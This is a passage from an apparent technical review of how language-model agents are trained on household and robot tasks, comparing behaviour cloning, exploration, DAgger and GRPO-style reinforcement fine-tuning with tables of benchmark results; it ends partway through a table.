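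After cloning, they trained on a fixed mixture of the demonstrations and the cloned model's attempts. With three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the full method solved 97.0% to 97.8% of unseen ALFWorld tasks. It scored 74.1 to 77.8 out of 100 on unseen tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments.

The paper tests cloning alone only on the ScienceWorld tasks and plots the results without giving numbers. Cloning alone did worse than the full method with every model, but the paper says it beat earlier methods. If that includes the strongest earlier method, cloning alone scored between that method's 68.3 and the full method's 77.8 with Llama-3-8B, so the reinforcement stage added at most 9.5 points. On this evidence, the demonstrations taught most of the task as well as the three formats.

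The demonstrations were least effective at teaching the agent when to stop. Zhen and colleagues list wrong "done" flags as a limitation, since the executor may stop too early or carry on too long. Their Llama-3-8B agent solved every unseen ALFWorld task of five types and 14 of the 17 Pick Two & Place tasks. The agent hadn't learned the output format completely reliably either. When collecting the cloned model's attempts, they let the planner and note-taker vary their output but made the executor always choose its most likely command, to avoid malformed actions.

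The strongest earlier method was GLIDER, from *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It has a planner and an executor, and its cloning loss penalizes length because pretrained models tend to write long sentences where the environment expects a short command. Hu and colleagues compared cloning alone, reinforcement learning alone and both in sequence on unseen ScienceWorld tasks.

| Model | Cloning only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
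|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B parameters | 44.5 | 50.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama, 3B | 48.1 | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama, 8B | 50.2 | 57.1 | 68.3 |

Even the models trained with "reinforcement learning only" learned from expert demonstrations, which made up a third of the data for that stage. The loss is a cloning loss that gives more weight to actions with a higher estimated value, so these models also saw the correct format thousands of times. Cloning first still added 11 points for the largest model, which is hard to explain if cloning teaches only the format. It may have taught something about the task, or the extra passes over the demonstrations may have helped.

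### Can a menu or a constrained decoder replace the format lesson?

If learning the output format and the valid actions were the main obstacle, it should be possible to overcome it without demonstrations. There are at least three ways to try.

Che and colleagues ran the same untrained 7B model with and without a list of admissible actions in the prompt. Its success rate was 11.5% with the list and 0.02% without it. Given 64 attempts per task, it solved 56% of tasks at least once with the list and 1% without it. So the list alone can produce the first successes that reinforcement fine-tuning needs. But the model often failed to use the list properly, and no action was carried out on 63% of steps.

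A list of valid actions also shows the agent more than the command grammar. ALFWorld offers `take bowl 1 from cabinet 4` only if the bowl is in that cabinet. Chen and Chen's script solved all 134 unseen games when it read only the list and never the room description. When they added fake "take" commands to the list at every stop, it solved 18.7%. Feng and colleagues' 7B agent, which trained with the list, solved 91.8% of the games normally and 74.6% with every observation blanked out. The list can therefore replace part of the agent's search for objects. Some environments, such as ScienceWorld, don't provide one.

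Constrained decoding can block tokens that would break the required format or, more strictly, any token that doesn't lead to an admissible command. *SoftSkill* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2026) used a mild version that inserted the opening command tag, so the model had to continue with a command. Before training, their 4B Qwen model solved 44 of 134 ALFWorld tasks this way and issued 5.2 rejected commands per episode.

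The forced tag also stopped the model from reasoning first. The same untrained model, given the same written instructions, solved about 89 tasks when it could write freely. Tao and colleagues warn against comparing the two set-ups directly, but the drop suggests that guaranteeing the format this way can hurt performance more than it helps.

The model can compute the probability of each command on the list of legal actions and choose among them, as the 2024 method TWOSOME does. Every choice is then readable and admissible, but this scoring tends to favor short commands. Suppose that `look` is one token with probability 0.05, and `take egg 1 from fridge 1` is nine tokens with probability 0.7 each. The longer command has a total probability of 0.04 and ranks below `look`, although each of its tokens is likely. Averaging over tokens corrects for this. The model also has to score every option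 at every step, which would mean 49 commands in Zhai and colleagues' example.

None of these methods helps with task completion or strategy. Zhai and colleagues' baseline, a conventional network that chose directly from a set of actions and so could not produce unreadable text, scored 0% on both ALFWorld and EZPoints after reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues' robot-arm policy learned the format through cloning and wrote valid output, but it completed only 14% of its test tasks.

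### Does the warm start teach "only format"?

The best evidence for this claim comes from an experiment without any demonstrations. Che and colleagues trained the 7B model with GRPO to predict what the environment would show next, but set its rewards by coin flip, which can't teach a model anything about kitchens. The table below shows roughly how many commands ran per episode, estimated from the average number of steps and the share of steps on which an action ran.

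| Model | Commands carried out per episode | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no list | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| Untrained, with list | 10.6 | 11.5% |
| Coin-flip rewards, no list | 12.3 | 14.3% |
| Coin-flip rewards, with list | 20.2 | 30.4% |

Without a list of valid actions, the untrained model issued about one command that ran in every two episodes. Training with random rewards raised that to 12, and success rose with it. Che and colleagues found that the trained models considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less, but why random rewards would cause this is unclear. When a model starts near zero, a large early gain may come mainly from learning to issue commands that run, so a jump from 0% to 15% success after a few demonstrations is weak evidence that it has learned household tasks.

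Evidence that demonstrations teach more than the output format comes from cases where the format was already handled. Tao and colleagues kept the language model frozen and trained only a block of input vectors that replaced the written instructions in the prompt, using 294 decisions from 31 successful runs by GPT-5.5. The decoder supplied the command tag both before and after training, so format validity could not explain the gains. Success rose from 44 to 91 of the 134 tasks, and the share of episodes containing a loop fell from 48% to 22%. Rejected commands fell from 5.2 to 2.5 per episode, partly because episodes became much shorter.

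In one of their examples, the agent could already write valid commands, and training taught it the procedure for examining a mug under a desk lamp. Before training, it went to the desk, switched on the lamp and tried to examine the mug without picking it up. The environment returned "Nothing happens", and the agent repeated variations of the same actions until step 50. After training, it went to the desk, took the mug and switched on the lamp, which completed the task in three steps.

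However, the untrained model also achieved roughly 91 successes when it was free to reason. The demonstrations may therefore have taught the model to do without reasoning what it could already do with it. Training on the teacher's full replies, including its reasoning, gave 91 successes, the same as training on the commands alone. This is weak evidence about the value of reasoning in general, because the model wasn't allowed to reason during the test. When the model was given the teacher's reasoning as input but trained only on the commands that followed, it had only 62 successes, because it had learned to act on reasoning that was missing at test time.

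Micheli and Fleuret's results suggest that demonstrations teach more than the output format. A model needs only a few examples to learn a short command format, but when they cloned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, success on unseen tasks rose from 40% with 42 demonstrations to 95% with all 3,553. The larger set probably improved both the model's grasp of admissible actions and its strategy, and their results can't separate the two. The better model solved only 57% of unseen tasks when people had written the goals in their own words, so some of what it had learned was how to follow ALFWorld's template sentences.

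How much of the warm start comes from learning the output format also depends on the model. The untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, started at 0% on ALFWorld, whereas a 35B Qwen model from 2026 solved 57.5% of the tasks in Tao and colleagues' tests with no training and no written instructions about the task. The set-ups differ, but a model that already solves more than half of the tasks has little left to learn about format, so demonstrations can improve it mainly by teaching it to choose better actions.

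## How much does exploration add after a small set of demonstrations?

Three studies cloned a policy on 42 or 100 demonstrations and then trained it on its own attempts. Success on held-out tasks rose by 20 percentage points in the earliest study, 43 in the next and 70 in the latest. Two of the studies also cloned a model on a much larger set of demonstrations, and exploration closed between about a third and nearly all of the gap to that model.

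### 42 demonstrations or 3,553

Micheli and Fleuret trained GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) on 42 ALFWorld demonstrations, seven for each task type. These were 1.2% of the 3,553 that the simulator supplies. After cloning them, the model went through 20 rounds of filtered self-imitation, with 400 attempts per round. A second copy of GPT-2 cloned all 3,553 demonstrations and did not explore. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

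| Training | Seen | Unseen | Seen, human-worded goals | Unseen, human-worded goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning on 42 demonstrations | 47 | 40 | 17 | 22 |
| The same, then filtered self-imitation | 69 | 60 | 32 | 37 |
| Cloning on 3,553 demonstrations | 91 | 95 | 42 | 57 |

Exploration closed half of the gap between the two cloned models on seen tasks and just over a third of it on unseen ones. Micheli and Fleuret also cloned models on intermediate numbers of demonstrations, and about 168 were enough to match the policy that had explored. So 8,000 attempts helped about as much as 126 extra demonstrations, or about 63 attempts per demonstration. That is a good trade in a text simulator, but it might be a bad one on a physical robot, where someone may have to reset the scene after every attempt.

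The shortfall is partly because filtered self-imitation gets most of its data from tasks the policy can already do. In a later rerun of this experiment, the cloned model solved 65% of seen cleaning tasks and 12% of seen tasks with two objects. If the 400 attempts in the first round followed the mix of tasks in the training set, they would yield about 48 successes at cleaning and 11 at placing two objects, even though the two-object tasks are more common.

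The small set was also enough only because GPT-2 had been pretrained on a lot of text. Shridhar and colleagues trained a model with almost no language pretraining on all 3,553 demonstrations, and it solved 10% of seen tasks and 9% of unseen ones. GPT-2, trained on 42 demonstrations, scored more than four times as high.

Scores for the models that started from 42 demonstrations had a standard deviation of up to 9 points across runs. Micheli and Fleuret picked the version of each model that did best on the seen tasks, so the seen scores are slightly inflated and the unseen scores are more reliable.

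### Learning from the failures too

Kruengkrai and Yoshino repeated the experiment in 2025 with the same model and 42 demonstrations chosen in the same way. Their policy explored for 10 rounds of 400 attempts, half as many as before. The first of their two changes was to give failed actions zero return, and so zero weight in training.

The second change used the failed attempts. A short program takes a successful attempt and a failed one with the same goal, possibly from different rooms. It copies every action that appears only in the failed attempt into the successful one, labels each copied action "Nothing happens", and cuts the result off where the successful attempt ended.

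In their example, the goal is to clean a butter knife and put it on the dining table. In the successful attempt, the agent takes butter knife 2 from the table, cleans it at the sink and puts it back. In the failed attempt, the agent goes to the countertop, takes an ordinary knife, and then tries to clean a butter knife it isn't holding. In the combined sequence, the agent takes butter knife 2, tries to go to the countertop and take the ordinary knife, gets "Nothing happens" both times, and then goes to the sink.

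Those replies are invented, since the simulator had allowed the trip to the countertop. But the copied actions have zero weight, so the model learns what to do after them without learning to produce them. Demonstrations rarely provide this practice. In one run, 4,000 attempts produced 1,426 failures and 1,962 successes without any failed action. The failures and successes shared 382 goals, which was enough to make 2,468 combined sequences at under a second each.

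| Training | Seen | Unseen | Seen, human-worded goals | Unseen, human-worded goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning on 42 demonstrations | 48 | 35 | 19 | 17 |
| Then filtered self-imitation | 76 | 68 | 35 | 37 |
| With zero return for failed actions | 82 | 76 | 39 | 44 |
| With recombined failures as well | 87 | 78 | 51 | 55 |

The second row is a rerun of Micheli and Fleuret's method, and it beat their scores by 7 and 8 points with half the attempts. Implementation details therefore mattered about as much as the zero return, which added 6 and 8 points. Comparisons within the table are still fair because all four rows come from the same code and are averages over five runs. The full method beat the rerun by a statistically significant margin in every column, while the zero return alone did so only on unseen tasks with template goals.

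Simpler treatments of failed actions did nearly as well as giving them a zero return. Deleting the failed actions from successful attempts gave 79% and 74%, and discarding every attempt that contained a failed action gave 80% and 75%. Keeping failed actions at zero weight helps mainly by making the recombination possible.

Part of the last row's gain also comes from extra training. When Kruengkrai and Yoshino trained the policy further on its successes alone, it reached 85% and 76% on template goals, so the recombined failures added only 2 points. On human-worded goals, they added 7 points to both scores. Adding the failures without recombining them lowered the unseen score to 70%, and training on only the unrecombined failures lowered it to 61%.

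The new objective helped most on hard tasks. On unseen two-object tasks, success rose from 5% after cloning to 32% with filtered self-imitation, 48% with the zero return and 53% with recombination. On unseen heating tasks, it rose from 63% after cloning to 95% with filtered self-imitation and stayed at 95% with the zero return and recombination.

Kruengkrai and Yoshino then tested the method with the same settings on ScienceWorld, where scores include partial credit. They used seven demonstrations for each of 24 task types, for a total of 164 out of 1,483. They also ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B, which is more than 20 times the size of GPT-2 medium, with half as many attempts per round.

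| Training | GPT-2 medium, seen | GPT-2 medium, unseen | Llama-3.1-8B, seen | Llama-3.1-8B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning on 164 demonstrations | 59.8 | 54.6 | 65.4 | 56.9 |
| Then filtered self-imitation | 65.8 | 59.4 | 70.0 | 60.3 |
| With zero return for failed actions | 66.3 | 60.5 | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| With recombined failures as well | 67.9 | 61.3 | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Cloning on all 1,483 demonstrations | 71.5 | 61.8 | 79.0 | 70.6 |

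On unseen tasks, exploration closed 93% of the gap left by having fewer demonstrations for GPT-2 and 59% for Llama. Both models gained 7 or 8 points, but Llama, the larger model, benefited much more from extra demonstrations, so its gap was wider. Llama's final score of 65.0 equals the one that Song and colleagues' preference training reached with a 7B model and every demonstration. The zero return helped less in ScienceWorld than in ALFWorld, which Kruengkrai and Yoshino attribute to successful ScienceWorld attempts containing fewer failed actions.

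In ALFWorld, the Llama model scored 61% and 66% on the two test sets after cloning 42 demonstrations, and exploration raised both scores to 92%. GPT-2 needed all 3,553 demonstrations to score 91% and 95%. So a stronger pretrained model with some exploration did about as well as a weaker model with 85 times as many demonstrations. On unseen tasks with human-worded goals, both models scored 57%, which suggests that neither more demonstrations nor more practice on template goals solves the problem of unfamiliar wording.

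### A robot arm controlled by written programs

Dai and colleagues' system, *EmbodyAgent*, applies the same sequence to a simulated robot arm. The policy is Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that reads both images and text. At each turn it writes a short explanation and then a Python program, which can call only two functions. One returns pictures from two cameras and the robot's own position readings, and the other moves the arm by one simulator step, using seven numbers that set translation, rotation and the gripper. The model has no ready-made "grasp" command, so it has to write its own loops.

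The tasks are the ten in LIBERO Spatial, a set of pick-and-place problems. Each task has 50 starting positions, and Dai and colleagues reserved ten of them for testing. The demonstrations came from Astra Medium, a frontier model that they could query but not inspect. They kept only its successful episodes, ten per task, which gave the 9B model 1,475 turns to copy. The median program in the demonstrations was three lines long.

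| Stage | Success on 100 test positions | Median model calls per test episode |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | – |
| After cloning | 14 | 36 |
| After 64 rounds of GRPO | 84 | 11 |

Before training, every episode ended in a format error. After cloning, 85 of the 86 failed episodes ran out of simulator steps, so the model was moving the arm but not finishing the task. After reinforcement fine-tuning, nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 80% to 100%. The tenth task rose only from 0 to 4 successes out of 10, and the teacher had also struggled longest on it.

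The reward combines 1 for success with the penalties for crashes and early failures described earlier:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.05\,k & \text{if the episode succeeds} \\ -0.2 & \text{if it fails within 50 simulator steps} \\ -0.05\,k & \text{if it fails later (but never below } -1) \end{cases}$$

Here $k$ is the number of programs that crashed. A successful episode receives a reward of at least 0.8, and a failed one receives at most 0.

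Discarding groups in which every episode has the same outcome focuses the updates on starting positions where the policy succeeds only some of the time, and those positions change as it improves. By the end, the policy succeeded in 87.7% of its training episodes. If that rate were the same everywhere, 35% of groups would contain only successes and be discarded. Filling the quota of 32 groups in each of 64 rounds takes at least 16,384 episodes, compared with 100 demonstrations.

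Reinforcement fine-tuning reduced the number of model calls from 36 to 11, although the reward doesn't include that number. The teacher averaged 14.8 turns in its successful episodes, so the cloned model used more than twice as many turns as its demonstrations, while the fine-tuned model used fewer. Each of the fine-tuned model's programs did more before requesting another image, but the median successful episode took longer, at 136 seconds compared with 117 after cloning.

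From round 11 to round 20, fewer than 5 of the 100 test episodes failed because of a program crash. The number began to climb at round 21 and stayed between 63 and 69 from round 24 to round 32, while test success fell from 40% to 34%. Dai and colleagues traced this to the error messages, which enter the history that the model reads and make the next program more likely to crash as well. Some episodes succeeded despite repeated crashes, and training then reinforced everything in them, including the faulty programs.

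The scaling step in GRPO helps to explain why the 0.05 penalty did so little. Suppose that one episode in a group succeeds and the other seven fail without a crash, for a reward of 0 each. If the success has reward $r$, the group's mean is $r/8$ and its standard deviation is $r/\sqrt{8}$, so its advantage is

$$\frac{r - r/8}{r/\sqrt{8}} = 2.47$$

When a group has only one success, the size of its reward cancels out of the advantage, so a success with four crashes is reinforced exactly as much as a clean one. With two successes, one clean and one with four crashes, the advantages are 1.84 and 1.37. Training then favors the clean episode but still raises the probability of every crashing program in the other.

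The penalty starts to work properly only when most episodes succeed, because differences between successes then make up more of the variation within a group. By round 64, crashes had fallen to 14 per 100 test episodes and success had risen to 84%. Dai and colleagues credit the penalty and safeguards such as ending a training episode at its fourth crash. But all of these had been in place since round 1 and had not prevented the loop, so it isn't clear what ended it. Kruengkrai and Yoshino's zero return is a more direct remedy because it would stop training from reinforcing the crashed programs at all, but nobody has tried it on this system.

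Total success also kept rising until round 26, even as crashes made up a growing share of failures, so at first the problem was visible only in a count of failures by type.

The result comes from a single training run, and the final score has a standard error of 3.7 points over 100 test episodes. Dai and colleagues also tested the model on the same 100 positions after every round and reported the best score. If ten late checkpoints were equally good and their scores independent, picking the best would add about 6 points to the estimate. The real effect is probably smaller because the checkpoints share the same test positions. Neither the sampling error nor the choice of the best checkpoint is nearly large enough to explain a rise from 14 to 84.

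A larger uncertainty is the right baseline for the 70 points. Dai and colleagues never cloned the model on more than 100 demonstrations, so we don't know how far imitation alone would have gone. Collecting more would have been slow, since the teacher needed 1,620 attempts at about 1,900 seconds of computation each, or roughly 850 hours. The teacher succeeded in only 32% of its valid attempts, averaged over the tasks. The 9B model exceeded that rate in training, which shows that exploration can take a policy beyond the teacher it copied.

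### Why cloning levels off: compounding errors

Dai and colleagues attribute the plateau at 14% to the difference between the teacher's histories and the model's own. The idea is an old one in robotics. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a cloned policy's mistakes compound, because each one can lead to a state the expert never visited, where further mistakes are more likely.

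Their bound takes a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits, and let $J$ be the expected total cost. Then

$$J(\text{clone}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the fact that a mistake can happen at any step, and the other from the fact that it can cause errors at all later steps.

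For example, suppose the clone has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step. In the worst case it never recovers, and it incurs a loss of 1 at every step from the mistake onwards. In the best case it recovers at once and incurs that loss for only one step.

| Steps in the task | Expected cost if mistakes are permanent | The bound $T^2\epsilon$ | Expected cost if the clone recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
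| 10 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.97 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 7.23 | 16 | 0.4 |

Doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the cost when mistakes are permanent and only doubles it when the clone recovers.

With a sparse reward, the loss grows more slowly with task length. A failed episode loses only the single reward at the end, so only the chance of failure matters. If mistakes are permanent, the same clone would fail 10% of 10-step tasks, 18% of 20-step tasks and 33% of 40-step tasks, which is closer to linear growth than quadratic. The bound $T^2\epsilon$ is therefore much too loose for a benchmark like ALFWorld, although the clone would still fail more often on longer tasks.

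The constant 1% is also a simplification. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independent errors at each step as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. It interprets that evidence as showing that long episodes tend to go either fine or catastrophically wrong. In *Pushing the Error Frontier*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed a small untrained model's failed ALFWorld attempts up to various points and let the model continue 16 times from each point. Its chance of finishing dropped at different stages in different attempts, so errors did not build up at a single rate.

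The turn counts in *EmbodyAgent* are more direct evidence of drift. The teacher's longest successful episode had 25 turns, and the cloned model's median test episode had 36. So in more than half of its test episodes, the model's history grew longer than any it had trained on.

A policy can also reduce compounding errors by making fewer decisions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains that a robot can do this by carrying out more actions each time it queries its policy. The drop from 36 calls to 11 may have helped *EmbodyAgent* in this way, but no experiment separated this effect from the model's other improvements.

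### DAgger, the classic remedy

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Clone a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
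4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as deciding whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. In the book episode, the expert would see the agent trying to close a side table and supply "go to sofa 1" instead. This correction gives the next policy an example of what to do in a state that no expert demonstration contains.

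The guarantee for DAgger replaces one factor of $T$:

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the states collected over all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately. Closing a side table wastes one step, so $u$ is about 1 and the total grows linearly with $T$. If a robot drops its only egg, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger is no better than cloning. Most mistakes in ALFWorld are of the first kind.

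Shridhar and colleagues used DAgger to train the first ALFWorld agent, BUTLER, for 50,000 episodes. It solved 40% of seen tasks and 37% of unseen ones, slightly less than GPT-2 did after cloning 42 demonstrations. This comparison is weak evidence about DAgger, because BUTLER lacked GPT-2's pretraining. It does suggest that the knowledge of language and kitchens GPT-2 gained in pretraining helped more than 50,000 corrected episodes.

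DAgger's main drawback is that it needs an expert at every step. ALFWorld's scripted expert is free to query, but a person or a frontier model is not. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) raises two more problems for language-model agents. Many actions can be judged right or wrong only once the task succeeds or fails. The expert is also often another language model that makes mistakes, while DAgger treats every correction as right.

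Researchers still use versions of DAgger's idea. In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores text that the student produced, so the training states are the student's own. *Pushing the Error Frontier* lets the student act as its own teacher by showing it a hint that it wrote after seeing how the episode turned out. Combined with GRPO, this brought a 4B model to 93.6% on seen ALFWorld tasks and 91.8% on unseen ones. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) describes a design that would separate the effects of histories and actions by pairing student or teacher histories with student or teacher actions. This gives four kinds of training data, including DAgger's pairing of student histories with teacher actions.

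Reinforcement fine-tuning also fixes the mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and the states the policy reaches, without further input from the expert. As in DAgger, the policy trains on states it reached itself, but it learns from the outcome of the whole episode instead of a correction at each step. This feedback is much weaker, which is one reason *EmbodyAgent* needed over 16,000 episodes. However, nobody has to label those episodes, and the policy isn't limited to what the expert would have done.

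### Is the compounding-error story right?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic penalty comes largely from how earlier work analysed cloning. The earlier analysis counts the clone's disagreements with the expert step by step and allows for each one to cause harm later in the episode. Their analysis instead uses the probability $\rho$ that the clone and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode.

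If the expert always makes the same choice in the same state, $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the clone is acting. The two take identical actions and see identical states until they first disagree, so the chance of a first disagreement doesn't depend on which one is in control. A clone that rarely departs from the demonstrations therefore also rarely departs from the expert's path when it acts alone, with no extra factor for task length.

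If the clone trains with the usual log-probability loss, the result is a bound on how much reward it loses:

$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{clone}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is expected reward, $R$ is the most reward an episode can give, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ and doesn't explicitly depend on the number of steps.

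For a sparse reward with $R = 1$, a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about $140/n$. With 3,553 demonstrations, the bound guarantees a success rate within 4 percentage points of the expert's. With 42, the bound is 3.3, which guarantees nothing because a success rate can't fall by more than 1. These figures are not predictions for GPT-2, which can represent far more than a million policies. But its scores show the same pattern, with too few demonstrations causing failure even on tasks of modest length.

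Foster and colleagues tested the claim on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the clone's shortfall didn't grow with episode length, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. The shortfall did grow in a third test, where a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complicated policy, which makes $|\Pi|$ larger.

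They also prove that no interactive method, DAgger included, can improve on cloning on every problem when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Interaction can still help on particular problems. In one they construct, the expert's first move is very hard to copy but easy to correct afterwards, so DAgger learns the task in a few episodes while cloning needs many demonstrations.

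The argument depends on the learner being able to represent the expert exactly, an assumption that is easy to break in practice. When the learner can't, some error remains no matter how many demonstrations there are, and under the standard step-by-step measure of that error, its effect again grows with the length of the task. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case and finds that errors from cloning can compound quadratically with task length, while interactive methods avoid this. Even ALFWorld may not fully meet the assumption, because its scripted expert reads the list of admissible actions and GPT-2 never saw that list.

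ALFWorld and *EmbodyAgent* also differ in whether the expert's choices are fixed. The $1/n$ rate applies when they are, as with ALFWorld's script. If the expert's choices vary and the variation affects the outcome, the shortfall shrinks only with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. *EmbodyAgent*'s teacher is a language model that succeeded on about a third of its valid attempts, so its choices did affect the outcome. Keeping only the successes removes only some of that variation.

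The theory therefore gives two possible reasons for the plateau at 14%: too few demonstrations, or a student that can't fully imitate its teacher. More demonstrations would fix the first problem, though each takes about 8.5 hours of teacher computation. Fixing the second would require training on the student's own states, through DAgger or reinforcement fine-tuning. Cloning the same 9B model on 200 and 400 demonstrations would help to tell them apart, because the success rate would keep climbing in the first case and stay near 14% in the second.

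## Is a warm start better than exploring with no demonstrations?

Training an agent "from scratch" can mean starting from random weights, without any knowledge of language or kitchens, or starting from a pretrained language model and skipping the demonstrations. Only the second is a serious alternative to a warm start, because pretraining supplies knowledge that demonstrations alone do not. Shridhar and colleagues' agent had almost no language pretraining, and after cloning all of ALFWorld's demonstrations it solved only about a tenth of the tasks.

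A clean comparison would train the same model twice with the same prompt, reward and number of attempts, cloning expert demonstrations first in only one run. None of the studies below does all of this on a household task, but several come close in different ways.

### ETO with and without cloning

Song and colleagues' method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), is the preference training described earlier, which pairs each failed attempt by the cloned model with the expert's demonstration of the same task. For ALFWorld, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to imitate 3,321 demonstrations, let it attempt each training task once, and ran one round of preference training. They also tested ETO on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent searches for a product and buys it. Every model, including the untuned one, had one worked example in its prompt.

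The table gives average rewards multiplied by 100. In ALFWorld this is the same as the success rate.

| Training | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Cloning | 60.0 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| Cloning, best of ten attempts at each test task | 62.1 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| Cloning, then filtered self-imitation | 62.9 | 66.4 | 63.6 |
| Cloning, then PPO | 22.1 | 29.1 | 64.2 |
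| Cloning, then preference training (ETO) | 68.6 | 72.4 | 67.4 |

Most of the final ALFWorld score comes from cloning. Preference training added 5.2 points on unseen tasks, or seven more tasks out of 134, which a single training run could produce by chance. It raised the score on unseen ScienceWorld tasks by more, from 53.0 to 65.0, so the benefit of preference training is probably real. In ALFWorld, a second and third round of preference training left the model worse than it had been after cloning, which Song and colleagues attribute to the fixed set of demonstrations and the all-or-nothing reward.

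In the best-of-ten row, the cloned model's extra attempts solved only about 2% more of the tasks. If its failures were due to chance, ten attempts at a 60% success rate would have solved nearly every task. Instead, the model failed the same tasks repeatedly, so its own attempts contained few successes to learn from.

Further training with PPO cut the unseen score from 67.2 to 29.1. Song and colleagues attribute this to instability, especially when the reward is only 0 or 1. So a warm start doesn't guarantee that the second stage will help.

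One experiment, run only on WebShop, tested how much the results depended on demonstrations by removing the cloning stage and letting the untuned model explore on its own. The model's attempts at the same task were ranked by reward, and it was then trained on the better attempts, on pairs of better and worse attempts, or on both in turn.

| Training on WebShop | Without cloning | After cloning |
|---|---|---|
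| None | 17.9 | 63.1 |
| Filtered self-imitation | 48.4 | 63.6 |
| Preference training | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| Filtered self-imitation, then preference training | 51.2 | not reported |

Filtered self-imitation alone closed two thirds of the gap between the untuned and cloned models. But the best result without demonstrations was 12 points below cloning alone and 16 points below the full method.

Preference training made the untuned model worse, probably because the winner in each pair was now the less bad of two poor attempts instead of an expert demonstration. The loss depends on the ratio of the two attempts' probabilities, so training can reduce it by making the loser less likely without making anything good more likely. Once self-imitation had produced some decent attempts, the same preference training added about 3 points.

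Song and colleagues chose WebShop because the untuned model already earns some reward there. WebShop gives partial credit for a purchase that matches some of the requested attributes, so two unsuccessful attempts can receive different rewards. In ALFWorld, the untuned model failed all 274 test tasks, and neither kind of training can learn from attempts that all score 0.

That doesn't prove that the test was impossible. Zero successes in 274 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%, and at that rate one pass through the training tasks would yield around 35 successes, close to the 42 demonstrations Micheli and Fleuret began with. Song and colleagues also had the model always choose its most likely words, and random sampling might have found a few successes. But nobody has reported trying it with this model.

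### Household agents that learned without demonstrations

Three early methods trained embodied agents without demonstrations by having the model choose from a fixed set of actions instead of writing its own commands. GLAM (2023) trained Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, in a text version of a grid world, where it scored six possible moves at each step. TWOSOME (2024) trained a 7B LLaMA model in a cooking game and a household simulator. LLaRP (2023) kept a LLaMA model frozen and trained smaller networks around it, one to read camera images and one to pick from a set of ready-made robot skills. It solved 42% of 1,000 unseen household tasks. These agents can't produce an unreadable command, so they start with a reasonable chance of doing something useful.

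GiGPO, a method from Feng and colleagues, became the standard baseline for training on ALFWorld without demonstrations. The model writes its reasoning and its command as free text. GiGPO keeps GRPO's comparison between whole rollouts and adds one between individual actions. After a group of rollouts finishes, it finds states that came up more than once, such as standing at the same closed fridge, and compares the actions taken there by their discounted return, which is the final reward multiplied by a factor below 1 for each remaining step.

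Take a discount factor of 0.95 and a state that came up three times. In one rollout, the agent made a useless detour from that state, came back, took the right action and succeeded. The detour happened 12 steps before the end and the right action 6 steps before it, so their returns are $0.95^{12} = 0.54$ and $0.95^{6} = 0.74$. In a second rollout, the agent took another action there and failed, for a return of 0. The mean is 0.43, so the advantages before any scaling are

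$$0.54 - 0.43 = 0.11, \qquad 0.74 - 0.43 = 0.31, \qquad 0 - 0.43 = -0.43$$

Plain GRPO would give the detour and the right action the same credit. GiGPO ranks the right action first without extra rollouts. But like plain GRPO, it learns nothing from a group in which every rollout scores 0.

Feng and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the step that gives rare successes so much weight. This made almost no difference on ALFWorld, where a 1.5B model scored 86.1% without the division and 86.7% with it.

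Several 2026 methods refine the comparison further. GraphGPO joins the states from all the rollouts into a graph and assigns credit along its edges. Zhang and colleagues' MCGPO adds a comparison between pairs of actions taken at the same stage of the task. The table gives ALFWorld success rates in percent for the Qwen2.5 chat models, all trained without demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues ran GraphGPO and MCGPO themselves and took the other scores from earlier papers.

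| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 14.8 |
| PPO | 54.4 | 80.4 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 77.6 |
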